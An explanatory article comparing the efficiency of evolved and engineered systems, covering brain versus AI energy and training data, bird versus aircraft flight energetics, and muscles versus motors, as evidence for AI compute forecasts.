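# Biological and engineered efficiency compared, as evidence about the brain and AI

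## What is being compared, and why does it bear on AI?

Birds and aircraft both fly. Muscles and motors both move joints, leaves and solar panels both capture sunlight, and eyes and cameras both detect light. In each pair, the first evolved and engineers designed the second. Comparing their efficiency means measuring how well each does the job and how much energy, weight, time or money it requires. Some AI forecasters also use these comparisons as evidence about how the brain compares with computers, which engineers are still developing.

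AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out a plan for collecting that evidence in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*. The plan lists 32 candidate problems, from flying to liver function. For each, the group proposes to find out how long engineers took to match evolution's best design, and how much energy or mass their first matching designs used. The more similar the answers are across problems, the more strongly the group would expect AI to follow the same pattern.

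### The argument in outline

The inference from other technologies to AI has five steps:

1. The human brain does a great deal on about 20 watts, and it learns to do so from roughly one childhood of experience.
2. Current AI systems need far more energy and far more data to learn.
3. In other technologies, engineers have worked on problems that evolution had already solved, and anyone can measure how close they came.
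4. AI is another case of the same kind.
5. So the usual outcome in those technologies is evidence about how close AI will come to the brain, and about how much computation AI as capable as a human would need.

A brain that draws 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours, almost 90,000 times as much, to train its model Grok 4, released in July 2025. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so it could be far off. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure closer to 50 gigawatt-hours for a typical leading language model, which is still about 14,000 times the brain's use.

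The data gap is about as large. According to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026), children hear between 10 million and 100 million words during early development, while developers often train large language models on 1 trillion to 10 trillion. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the roughly 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have encountered.

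### Reference classes and three possible records

Drawing conclusions about AI from motors and solar cells depends on a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new case of the same kind. For example, someone can estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take from how long other people's took, without adding up the time for plumbing and tiling. This works only if the past cases resemble the new one and agree with each other. If engineers had fallen short of biology by a factor of 100 every time, it would be reasonable to apply that factor to AI, but if their results ranged from ten times better than biology to ten thousand times worse, the average would predict very little.

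If engineers usually catch up with evolved designs, even on the measures where those designs excel, then the gap between AI and the brain is probably temporary. In that case, AI should eventually learn what a person learns with roughly as much energy and experience, and the amount of computation the brain does is a fair guide to how much human-level AI will ultimately need.

Engineered systems might instead tend to surpass biology on other measures, while biology stays ahead on those where it already does well. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) describes flight this way. Only aircraft carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but until drones came along, no aircraft could replace the carrier pigeon for delivering one small parcel. If AI follows this pattern, it would overtake people in speed or volume of work while still using more energy and data to learn. The brain's figures would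 then be a poor guide to when AI will become useful, because a machine can be useful long before it is efficient.

It is also possible that engineered systems will remain less efficient than biological ones by a large factor, however long engineers work on them. If the factor is similar from case to case, a forecaster can multiply an estimate of the brain's computation by it and ask when anyone will be able to afford that much computation. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has tried to estimate such a factor in an informal survey.

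A well-known forecast already uses a version of this reasoning. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report takes the brain as a "proof of concept" and derives several estimates of the computation that such an AI would need. One of them starts from the computation that a brain performs between birth and age 32. In a guide to the report, Epoch AI says one reason this total might be too low is that the things people build are generally not very efficient compared with nature's. Evidence about wings and leaves bears on that generalisation, so it can change a forecast about AI.

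### The measures

"Efficient" has several meanings, and a design can be good on one of them and bad on the next.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | Useful output divided by the energy that went in, with both the output and the energy source stated | Electricity from a solar panel, divided by the energy of the sunlight that falls on it |
| Specific power | Power per kilogram of muscle, motor or engine | Watts per kilogram of flight muscle |
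| Speed | Distance, or number of operations, per second | A falcon's dive; a chip's arithmetic |
| Build cost | The energy or money it takes to make a device or grow an organ, as distinct from running it | The energy a plant spends on growing a leaf |
| Payback time | How long an energy-gathering system must run to return the energy that went into making it | The running time before a solar panel has repaid its own manufacture |

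For movement there is a further measure, the cost of transport. It divides the energy a traveller uses by the traveller's weight times the distance:

C = E / (m·g·d)

Here E is the energy in joules, m the mass in kilograms, g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and d the distance in metres. The units cancel, so C is a pure number that can be compared between a mouse and a train. A lower C is better. A 70 kg person walking at one metre per second uses about 231 watts. A kilometre takes 1,000 seconds, so E is about 231,000 joules. mgd is 70 × 9.81 × 1,000, or about 687,000 joules, which makes C about 0.34.

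Suppose the same person drives a car that weighs 1,500 kg with the driver inside and burns six litres of petrol per 100 kilometres, or about 2 million joules per kilometre. Its cost of transport is about 0.14, much lower than for walking. But most of the weight it moves is its own, and per person carried it uses almost nine times as much energy as walking. It is also nearly 30 times as fast on an open road. All three comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the goal is to move mass, move a person or arrive quickly.

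A bicycle changes the result again, without an engine. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature’s Most Efficient Traveler* plots the energy used per unit of weight and distance against body weight. Riding a bicycle moves a person from among the less efficient land animals to the line for swimming animals. The wheels roll with little friction and the frame holds the rider up, so the same muscles take the rider much further on the same food.

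The ranking of AI and the brain can reverse in the same way. People talk at about 200 words a minute, and Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by that rate to get 6 joules per word. Language models on ordinary data-centre chips use less energy per word, but this depends on serving many users at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model from memory across all of them. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in a little under two minutes. Longer jobs take far more energy. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of around 50 watt-hours for a request to an AI agent that reasons at length, which is as much as a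 brain uses in two and a half hours. Whether the agent uses less energy than a brain depends on how long a person would take to do the same task.

The result also depends on where the accounting starts. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made this point in February 2026 when an interviewer asked about AI's electricity use. He said that training a human takes 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he thought the fair test was the energy per answer after training, and that AI had "probably" already caught up on this test. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that choice of test, but the objection about food is valid, within limits. Counting the whole body, which runs on roughly 100 watts, shrinks the Grok 4 gap fivefold, to about 18,000. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical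 Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that such comparisons are meaningful only when the system boundary and the accounting rules are explicit.

### Computation and the brain's figures

Forecasters usually compare amounts of computation rather than energy, because the energy used per calculation changes with every generation of chips. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second, a measure of hardware speed. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model, or the estimated equivalent for a brain learning over a lifetime.

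The standard source for the brain's speed in these units is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. Its main method estimates how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Carlsmith found it plausible that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

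These are rough estimates of how much computation would probably be enough, and a more efficient program might need less. They do not assume that neurons perform anything like FLOP.

Hardware of this speed was already on sale in 2020. Carlsmith cites a $10,000 chip that ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a $1 billion supercomputer that ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith also cites an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

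### Efficient hardware or efficient learning?

People who call the brain efficient may mean that its hardware uses little energy per operation, or that its learning method needs few operations and few examples to pick up a skill. Zador and colleagues make both claims under one heading. On hardware, they argue that computers keep memory and processor apart and use far more energy moving data between them than doing arithmetic. Neurons and synapses (the junctions between neurons), they say, store information and compute in the same place, and only a small fraction of neurons fire at any moment. On learning, they say that a child can recognise dogs after a handful of examples.

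Engineers could close one of these gaps and leave the other wide open. A chip built like a brain would cut the electricity bill of a model that still had to read trillions of words, and a better learning method would cut the reading on the same old chips. The two multiply together:

energy to learn = operations needed to learn × energy per operation

With the figures above, the 90,000-fold gap between Grok 4 and a 20-year-old brain splits up as follows.

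| If matching the brain takes | Grok 4's training used this many times more operations | Each operation cost this many times more energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 80,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 800 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 8 | 11,000 |

The electricity estimates fix the product, so it is the same in every row. How it divides between hardware and learning depends entirely on which value in Carlsmith's range is used. At the bottom of the range, data centres already use about as little energy per operation as the brain, and learning accounts for the whole gap. At the top, hardware accounts for nearly all of it.

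Olin-Ammentorp separately estimates, from the number of synapses and how often neurons fire, that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. On the crude assumption that one such operation is equivalent to one FLOP, the hardware factor is between about 8 and 80. That would leave a learning factor of at least 1,000. There is also a dispute about how much better than the brain physical limits would allow any hardware to be.

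The operations column reflects more than waste, because some of the extra computation gave Grok 4 knowledge that no 20-year-old has. Its training covered far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Training machines on a child's data gives better evidence about learning alone. Feng and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of what young children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said at home, about 2.8 million tokens in all. One model picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 50%, no better than guessing. Faster or more energy-efficient chips would not have changed either score. However, the models had less language than a child gets, and they had only the words, while the children could also see and touch what people were talking about.

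A child also starts with brain areas and an overall pattern of connections that the genome lays down before any experience, as Zador and colleagues point out, whereas developers usually start training from random settings. Counting only "one childhood" therefore leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the genome. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 20 years of brain activity comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI reports Cotra's estimate for all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons as around 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 17 orders of magnitude more.

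## Are aircraft more efficient than birds?

AI Impacts has finished its comparison of evolved and engineered flight, one of the problems on its list. *Flights of wonder*, the post announcing the comparison, concluded that "Evolution mostly won." The wandering albatross used less energy to move a kilogram a given distance than any of the nine machines in the study, but the study counted only the food energy the bird burns, and an albatross gets most of its energy for flying from the wind. Among fliers that supply their own power, a large airliner is about as efficient as the best long-distance birds and several times more efficient than small songbirds. It also flies many times faster than either. Small flying machines do worse than animals, especially in range.

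### What sets the energy cost of flight

In level flight at a steady speed, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, the resistance of the air. To travel a distance d, a flier has to do work equal to the drag multiplied by d. The lift-to-drag ratio, L/D, is the number of newtons of lift the flier gets for each newton of drag. Since lift equals the weight, m·g, the drag is m·g divided by L/D. An engine or muscle turns only a fraction η of its fuel's energy into work against drag, so the flier uses

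E = m·g·d / (η × L/D)

Dividing by m·g·d gives the cost of transport:

C = 1 / (η × L/D)

A cost of transport of 0.17, for example, requires η × L/D to be about 6. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 18 would achieve this if its engine turned a third of its fuel's energy into useful work.

In still air, a glider's lift-to-drag ratio equals the number of metres it travels forward for each metre of height it loses, as Harvey and Inman explain in *Aerodynamic efficiency of gliding birds vs comparable UAVs* (2021). Some of the drag comes from producing lift. The air under a wing is at higher pressure than the air above it, so it flows around the tip and forms a vortex that carries energy away. Longer wings reduce this loss. The rest of the drag comes mainly from friction and from the shape of the body and wings.

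### The AI Impacts study

AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), written mainly by Ronny Fernandez, covers two animals and nine machines. The group chose them informally. It started with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, picking the two animals because they fly long distances and have very different bodies. Their scores per kilogram were surprisingly close, so the group looked for machines that use very little fuel. It found the paramotor (a paraglider with a propeller on the pilot's back) and two record-breaking aircraft: the Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel on pedal power, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of petrol. The group also included several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure". It wanted to include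 microdrones but found no data on them.

The study uses two measures. The first is a score for mass times distance per unit of energy, in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). The cost of transport is the reciprocal of this score divided by g, or C = 1 / (9.81 × score). The second measure is distance per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule, without adjusting for the flier's mass.

| Flier | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Cost of transport at the mean score | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
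|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 0.05 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.17 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.22 | 0.0078 |
| P-51 Mustang (fighter) | 0.25–0.50 | 0.27 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 0.32 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 0.49 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Vickers Vimy (bomber) | 0.081–0.25 | 0.60 | 0.025–0.050 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 0.85 | 32 |
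| Paramotor | 0.058–0.10 | 1.3 | 0.36 |
| Wright Model B | 0.036–0.12 | 1.3 | 0.10–0.21 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 2.4 | 0.080–0.18 |

Per kilogram, the albatross is about two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the 747. Four of the machines have better mean scores than the butterfly. The Gossamer Albatross uses about as much energy per kilogram as walking does, which makes sense, since human legs power both.

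AI Impacts treats these scores as weak evidence about the best that evolution or engineers could do, because the sample is small and none of the animals or machines exists only to score well on these measures. It also notes that the scores per kilogram fall in a fairly narrow range, which suggests that much better ones would be hard to reach. There is some support for this in the formula, since efficiency cannot exceed 1 and most of the lift-to-drag ratios that Harvey and Inman collected for bird-sized drones are between 3 and 14, which limits how much the product of the two can vary.

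### Distance per unit of energy mostly rewards being small

The monarch flies 3,000 to 20,000 times as far per joule as the best machine, the Spirit of Butts' Farm. Most of that lead comes from the monarch's lower weight. A lighter flier needs less lift, so it meets less drag and uses less energy per metre, even if its wings and muscles are no better. The model plane's two scores imply a mass of about 4 kg, some 6,000 times that of a 0.6-gram butterfly. At the mean scores, the monarch flies 11,000 times as far per joule, so efficiency per kilogram accounts for a factor of less than two.

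The butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as the 747 on the same energy, although it is only about a third as efficient per kilogram. Its low energy use per kilometer is an advantage for jobs that a tiny flier can do, such as carrying a very small sensor. It doesn't help with moving people, because moving more weight takes more butterflies, and their energy use adds up.

### The albatross and the wind

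*Flying at No Mechanical Energy Cost* (Sachs, Traugott and colleagues, 2012) assumes a maximum lift-to-drag ratio of 20 for the albatross. For a bird with perfect muscles, the formula then gives a cost of transport of 1/20, or 0.05. That equals the study's mean figure for the living bird, so if the albatross powered its own flight, its muscles would have to be about 100% efficient and the rest of its body would have to use no energy.

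Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, divided an average ground speed of 12 metres per second by a metabolic power of 50 watts, which gives 240 metres per kilojoule. The 50 watts come from an earlier estimate that an albatross's metabolic rate in flight is 2.35 times its basal (resting) rate. Fernandez then multiplied the 240 metres per kilojoule by body masses from 5.9 to 12.7 kg to get the range of 1.4 to 3.0. The range therefore reflects only differences in body mass, not uncertainty about speed or energy use.

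The birds with that ground speed were soaring on the wind. Sachs and colleagues calculate that an 8.5 kg albatross would need 81 watts of mechanical power to fly at 70 kilometres an hour in still air. The living bird's whole metabolism in flight is only 50 watts, about 21 of which it would use at rest. If the other 29 all went to flight muscles with an efficiency of 23%, a standard value in models of bird flight, the muscles would deliver less than 7 watts, under a tenth of the power needed in still air.

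With the same 23% efficiency and a lift-to-drag ratio of 20, an albatross that flapped all the way would have a cost of transport of about 0.22, slightly worse than the 747's. At 30% efficiency, it would match the 747. That lift-to-drag ratio may be too high. Harvey and Inman report that one theoretical model's estimate of the albatross's ratio is 40% lower than another's, and that no one has measured a living albatross in a wind tunnel.

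#### How dynamic soaring works

Over the sea, friction with the surface slows the lowest air, so the wind is stronger a few metres up. Albatrosses exploit this difference, a technique that biologists call dynamic soaring. Sachs and colleagues attached precise GPS loggers to 20 wandering albatrosses on the Kerguelen islands in the southern Indian Ocean. The birds never flew in straight lines. They repeated a cycle with four parts:

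1. The bird climbs into the wind.
2. It turns downwind at the top, about 15 metres up.
3. It descends with the wind behind it.
4. It turns back into the wind just above the water.

In the cycle analysed most closely, which took about 15 seconds, the bird gained energy equal to about 360% of what it had at the start. Most of the gain was in speed, and it came around the upper turn, as the wind carried the bird along. The bird gained energy much faster than flapping could supply it. It lost some of that energy in the lower turn, but less than it had gained, because the wind there was weaker. The difference was enough to offset the energy lost to drag.

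Sachs and colleagues measured energy relative to the ground. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal dynamic soaring trades off energy harvest and directional flight*, use speed relative to the air instead, and in their account the bird gains energy while climbing into the wind and while diving with it. Their equation for the rate at which it gains energy is

rate = ½·m·U²·σ·sin(2γ)·sin(ψ) − D·U

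U is the bird's airspeed, σ is the increase in wind speed per metre of height, γ is the angle of climb and D is the drag. The angle ψ is 90° when the bird heads straight into the wind and −90° when it flies straight downwind. If the wind is the same at every height, σ is zero and only the loss to drag remains. The gain is largest when the bird climbs at 45° directly into the wind or dives at 45° directly downwind. Albatrosses usually travel across the wind, and neither of these takes them that way, so they alternate between gaining energy and using it to make progress.

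Albatrosses appear to be very good at dynamic soaring. According to *Seabird trajectories map onto a reduced optimal-control bound for dynamic soaring*, their flights come closer than those of shearwaters to the theoretical minimum effort for their speed. But dynamic soaring depends on the wind. *Flight speed and performance of the wandering albatross with respect to wind* (Richardson, Wakefield and Phillips, 2018), the source of the 12 metres per second figure, gives a minimum wind of about 3 to 4 metres per second for sustained soaring. It also reports that the wind pushes the birds downwind at about half the wind speed. This adds to the distance in some directions and subtracts from it in others, and the fastest progress upwind was only about 9 metres per second.

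#### The same allowance for other fliers

AI Impacts says that its score leaves out the wind's energy. That is the right choice for estimating how much food an albatross needs to cross an ocean, since the wind's energy doesn't come from the bird's food. But it makes the score a poor comparison of a bird's muscles and wings with an aircraft's engines and wings.

Air currents also help the monarch. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that the butterfly soars for half of its flight in the low estimate and 85% in the high one, which also assumes that soaring takes no more energy than resting. The page's figures for powered flight alone imply a cost of transport of 1.2 to 1.7, or seven to ten times the 747's. These figures are very rough, partly because the metabolic rate comes from another butterfly. The page also quotes an estimate that a monarch's fat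 could fuel 11 hours of powered flight or 1,060 hours of soaring. The monarch's lead on distance does not depend on the wind, since even one that only flapped would go more than 3,000 times as far on a joule as the Spirit of Butts' Farm.

Aircraft can also draw energy from their surroundings. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives this 75 kg solar-powered drone a score of 111.7 kg·m/J, about 50 times the albatross's mean. A plane with that score would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100, even with perfect motors. AI Impacts got the score by dividing a 56,000 km flight by the energy in a single battery charge, although the plane's solar panels recharged the batteries every day. The page also gives the flight's length as 26 days, which was the previous record, while the US Army article it quotes gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. Counting one full charge for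 each of the 62 days cuts the score to 1.8 kg·m/J, and that still leaves out the solar power that ran the motors directly during the day.

So the best engineered flier is far more efficient than the albatross if we don't count energy from the surroundings, but the albatross has no clear lead over an airliner if we do.

### Fliers that supply their own power

The best direct measurements of powered flight come from small birds. Macías-Torres, Friman and colleagues (2026), in *Flight energetics of barn swallows across speeds*, flew six young swallows in a wind tunnel. They measured how much energy the birds burned by injecting them with labelled carbon and tracking how fast it left their bodies. They measured how much of that energy reached the air by using a laser and cameras to record the moving air behind the wings. The swallows transferred at most 7% of the energy they burned to the air,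 while thrush nightingales flown earlier in the same tunnel had reached 15%.

The swallows' cost of transport averaged 1.1 and the nightingales' 0.78, about five to seven times that of the 747. Most of the loss happened inside the body, before the energy reached the air, so the wings don't explain the gap. Counting only the energy that reached the air, the swallows' cost of transport was about 0.07, equivalent to a lift-to-drag ratio of about 14. The swallows may look somewhat less efficient in the tunnel than they are in the wild, because they drifted from side to side and the measurement of energy in the air left out that extra effort.

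Larger birds generally convert energy better, and some fly very long distances without stopping. In the late 1950s, many ornithologists doubted that a bird could fly 860 km non-stop across the Gulf of Mexico (Hedenström 2010, *Extreme Endurance Migration*). In October 2022, a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 km from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days and one hour, according to Guinness World Records' *Longest non-stop migration by a bird*. It did so without eating on the way, and godwits flap their wings rather than soar like albatrosses.

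That distance puts a limit on how inefficient the bird can have been. As a flier burns fuel it gets lighter, so its range is

distance = e / (g·C) × ln(starting mass / final mass)

where e is the energy in a kilogram of fuel, about 39 million joules for fat. If the godwit burned half of its starting mass, its cost of transport averaged about 0.20. Burning 60% would make it 0.27. Tailwinds may have helped, but this is still close to the 747's 0.17, from an animal that weighs well under a kilogram.

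The 747's score depends on how full the plane was. Fernandez (2020) used a fuel consumption of 10.77 kg per kilometre and every mass from 184 tonnes (empty) to 397 tonnes (maximum at take-off). The true score for a loaded flight lies between these extremes, and the mean score corresponds to about 290 tonnes.

Aircraft have improved quickly by this measure. The 747-400, a design from the 1980s, is nearly 15 times as efficient per kilogram as the Wright Flyer of 1903. Airlines now use 80% less fuel per journey than they did with the first commercial jets, according to Boeing's *Fuel efficiency through the jet age*. *Trends in Fuel Efficiency, Selected Passenger Jet Planes* attributes about 70% of the improvement in recent decades to engines and 25% to aerodynamics. Boeing, which has an interest in promoting newer planes, thinks fuel per flight could fall by another 35–40% by 2050. If weight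 stayed the same, that would reduce a cost of transport of 0.17 to about 0.10. But some of the savings will come from lighter planes, which burn less fuel to carry the same passengers but don't necessarily burn less per kilogram of aircraft.

### Gliding

Comparing birds and aircraft as they glide tests only the wings and body, not the muscles or engine. Harvey and Inman expected birds to glide better than drones of similar size, but found no definitive evidence either way. The best living birds in wind tunnels, a swift and a jackdaw, had lift-to-drag ratios of about 13. Most comparable drones had ratios between 3 and 14, but a volcano-monitoring drone reached 18 and an unpowered glider 24. The birds' figures are minimums, because researchers tilt the tunnel to make the glide shallower until the bird starts to flap, and they can't tell whether it could have kept gliding.

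The best crewed sailplanes, with wings more than 25 metres across, have lift-to-drag ratios above 60, about three times the value that Sachs and colleagues assume for an albatross. They climb on rising air, as vultures do, and need no fuel once they are up. But the design depends heavily on the job, since a wing that long would be useless to a bird that has to land on a nest.

### Speed, payload and control

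Aircraft are much faster than birds. The record godwit averaged 51 kilometres an hour, and a 747 cruises at about 900. Wandering albatrosses can average more than 127 kilometres an hour for over eight hours, according to Sachs and colleagues, but only with help from strong winds. The airliner achieves its low cost of transport at a speed no bird could approach. It can also carry over 200 tonnes of fuel, passengers and cargo, which is more than half its maximum take-off weight. A godwit's load on a long migration is nearly all fat for its own use.

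Birds are better than aircraft at adjusting their flight. Swifts, falcons and pigeons flex their wings as their speed changes, and a jackdaw can adjust its stability by changing the shape of its wings and then fold them against its body. The tail of a conventional aircraft pushes down to keep the plane stable, which wastes some lift, but Harvey and Inman cite measurements showing that the tails of two owl species and a goshawk produce lift while the bird glides. A bird can also land on a branch, while a 747 needs a long runway. The AI Impacts scores don't measure turning or landing.

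They cannot measure hovering either, because a hovering flier covers no distance and its cost of transport is infinite. Power is the better measure. In theory, the least power that can hold up a weight W is

P = W × √(W / (2ρA))

where ρ is the density of the air and A is the area that the wings or rotors sweep. The same limit applies to a hummingbird and a helicopter. Both hover more cheaply if they are light and sweep a large area, so that they push a lot of air down slowly. Large machines can hover with heavy loads, but very small ones struggle to stay up for long.

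### Flight at the size of small birds and insects

Air behaves differently around small wings. Engineers describe the change with the Reynolds number, which compares the effect of the air's momentum with the effect of its stickiness:

Re = ρ·c·U / μ

Here c is the width of the wing from front to back, U the airspeed and μ the air's viscosity. Gliding birds have Reynolds numbers between about 15,000 and 520,000. Below about 70,000, air that separates from a smooth wing does not reattach, and performance gets much worse. Harvey and Inman found only one comparable drone in this range, a disposable glider called CICADA with a lift-to-drag ratio of 3. The swift, the jackdaw and a laggar falcon all did far better at similar Reynolds numbers. CICADA's designers wanted it to be cheap and easy to stack, so it doesn't show the best that engineers can do. Still, birds seem to have solved a problem at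 these Reynolds numbers that engineers have not. Their rough feathers may help by keeping the air closer to the wing.

Small drones have a larger problem with energy storage. Zephyr's advanced batteries hold about 1.6 million joules per kilogram, while fat holds about 25 times as much. A drone with the godwit's cost of transport of 0.20 and batteries that made up half its weight would fly about 400 km, compared with the godwit's 13,560. Batteries also weigh the same when they are empty, while a bird gets lighter as it flies. UAH's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications* reports that even state-of-the-art drones cannot match the monarch's 3,000 km migration. However, the butterfly soars for much of the way and can feed on nectar.

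One solution is for drones to take energy from the wind, as albatrosses do. Energy Daily describes a project in which university researchers, with partners in industry and at MIT, are designing flight controls to make this possible. The technique would help most over open water, where the wind is strong and steady.

Insects are harder to match. *Bio-Inspired Drag Reduction, Power Management, and Energy Harvesting* (2025), a review of bird and insect flight, explains that smaller fliers have to beat their wings faster to stay up, and that the energy on board severely limits what small drones can do. In January 2025 engineers at MIT presented a flapping robot lighter than a paperclip that could hover for about 1,000 seconds. It got its electricity through a wire, whereas a monarch butterfly of about the same weight carries all its own fuel.

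## Are motors better than muscles?

An electric motor can turn more than 90% of the electricity it receives into mechanical work, while muscles turn only 15–35% of the energy in food into work. But power stations typically lose half or more of their fuel's energy in making electricity. When that loss is included, motors are only slightly more efficient than muscles. Batteries also hold far less energy than the same weight of fat, so animals can travel much further without refuelling. Motors clearly deliver more power for their weight. Even so, robots ran worse than animals for decades, and humanoid robots did not beat the human records for the 100 metres and the half-marathon until 2026.

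### From food to movement

Muscle cells first use the energy in food to make ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that powers most of the work cells do. This happens mainly in the mitochondria. The ATP then drives a protein called myosin, which forms cross-bridges between two sets of filaments in the muscle. Each cross-bridge repeatedly attaches to the neighbouring filament, pulls it along and lets go, splitting one ATP molecule per cycle. As billions of them do this, the filaments slide past each other and the muscle shortens.

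The overall efficiency is the product of the two steps:

work / food energy = (ATP energy / food energy) × (work / ATP energy)

Barclay, in *Using energetics to understand the basis of diverse muscle function*, reports that the first step is 70–80% efficient in every muscle studied and the second is 20–45% efficient. Overall efficiency ranges from 15% in a fast mouse muscle to 35% in a slow tortoise muscle, with heart muscle near the bottom. *An Equivocal Final Link*, which relies mostly on data from rats and mice, estimates 80% for the first step and 20% for the second, or 16% overall.

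The second step can be at most about 50% efficient. According to *Energetics of Contraction* (2015), each ATP molecule provides about 100 zeptojoules (10⁻¹⁹ joules), and a cross-bridge can do at most 50 zeptojoules of work with it. Tortoise cross-bridges come close to this limit, at 47%, but *Advances in understanding the energetics of muscle contraction* (2023) gives only 20–30% for most other muscles.

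The other muscles gain speed. Cross-bridges that detach sooner let a muscle shorten faster, but they do less work per ATP. *Energetics of Contraction* compares two mouse muscles. While contracting, the slow one turned up to 46% of the energy it released into work, and it could shorten by 5.2 times its own length per second. The figures for the fast one were 30% and 8.9 lengths per second, and it produced more power.

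Muscles also use energy when they do no work. When someone holds a suitcase still, the cross-bridges in their muscles keep splitting ATP, so the efficiency is zero. Pumping calcium and sodium out of the fluid inside the muscle fibres accounts for 30–40% of the ATP used in such a contraction.

### From fuel to a turning motor

In an electric motor, current flows through coils of wire in a magnetic field, and the resulting force turns a shaft. The losses are mostly heat from the coils' resistance, with smaller losses in the iron parts, the bearings and the electronics that control the current. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024), a review of legged animals and machines, puts the efficiency of motors at up to 90% or more and that of muscle fibres in most animals at about 30%.

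That comparison is fair as far as it goes, because electricity and ATP are both energy that something else has already converted from fuel. To start from the fuel, the motor's account has to include the power station, the grid and the battery. Suppose that a gas-fired station turns 50% of its fuel's energy into electricity, the grid delivers 94% of that, and 88% survives charging and discharging a battery. These are round but typical figures. With a 90% efficient motor, the overall efficiency is

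0.50 × 0.94 × 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.37

If the electricity comes from a coal-fired station that is 35% efficient, the motor's overall efficiency falls to 0.26, well inside the range for muscle. The best gas-fired stations reach about 60%, which would raise it to 0.45.

A 70 kg person who climbs stairs to a height of 100 metres does 70 × 9.81 × 100 joules of work, or about 69 kilojoules (kJ). A battery-powered winch that lifts the same weight to the same height does the same amount of work.

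| Stage, working backwards | Person | Winch |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | 69 kJ | 69 kJ |
| Supplied to the muscle or motor | 208 kJ of ATP energy (33% efficient) | 76 kJ of electricity (90%) |
| Drawn from the socket | – | 87 kJ (88%) |
| Leaving the power station | – | 92 kJ (94%) |
| Food or fuel used | 277 kJ of food (75%) | 185 kJ of gas (50%) |

The person burns about 7 grams of fat, not counting what the rest of the body needs to stay alive. The winch uses two-thirds as much energy as the person if its electricity comes from gas, and almost as much if it comes from coal. A petrol engine that is 25% efficient, the figure Burden and colleagues use, would need 275 kJ, practically the same as the person.

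None of these totals includes the energy used to grow the food or extract the gas. Wind and solar power burn no fuel, so a comparison with them has to start from the energy of the wind or sunlight.

### Power, force and upkeep

Efficiency is only one reason to choose a motor. The values below for power, force and build cost are rough, and individual designs vary widely.

| Measure | Muscle | Electric motor | Petrol engine |
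|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 15–35% from food | Up to 90% or more from electricity; about 26–45% from fuel | About 25% from fuel |
| Specific power | Up to a few hundred W/kg | Thousands of W/kg at peak | 500–1,000 W/kg in cars |
| Force per area | 200–300 kilopascals across the muscle | 10–50 kilopascals on the surface of the rotor | About 1,000 kilopascals on the piston, on average |
| Speed | 5–9 lengths per second in mice | Often more than 10,000 turns a minute | Around 6,000 turns a minute |
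| Self-repair | Yes, and training strengthens it | No | No |
| Build cost | About 10 megajoules (MJ) of food energy per kg | Tens of MJ per kg, or more with rare-earth magnets | Tens of MJ per kg |

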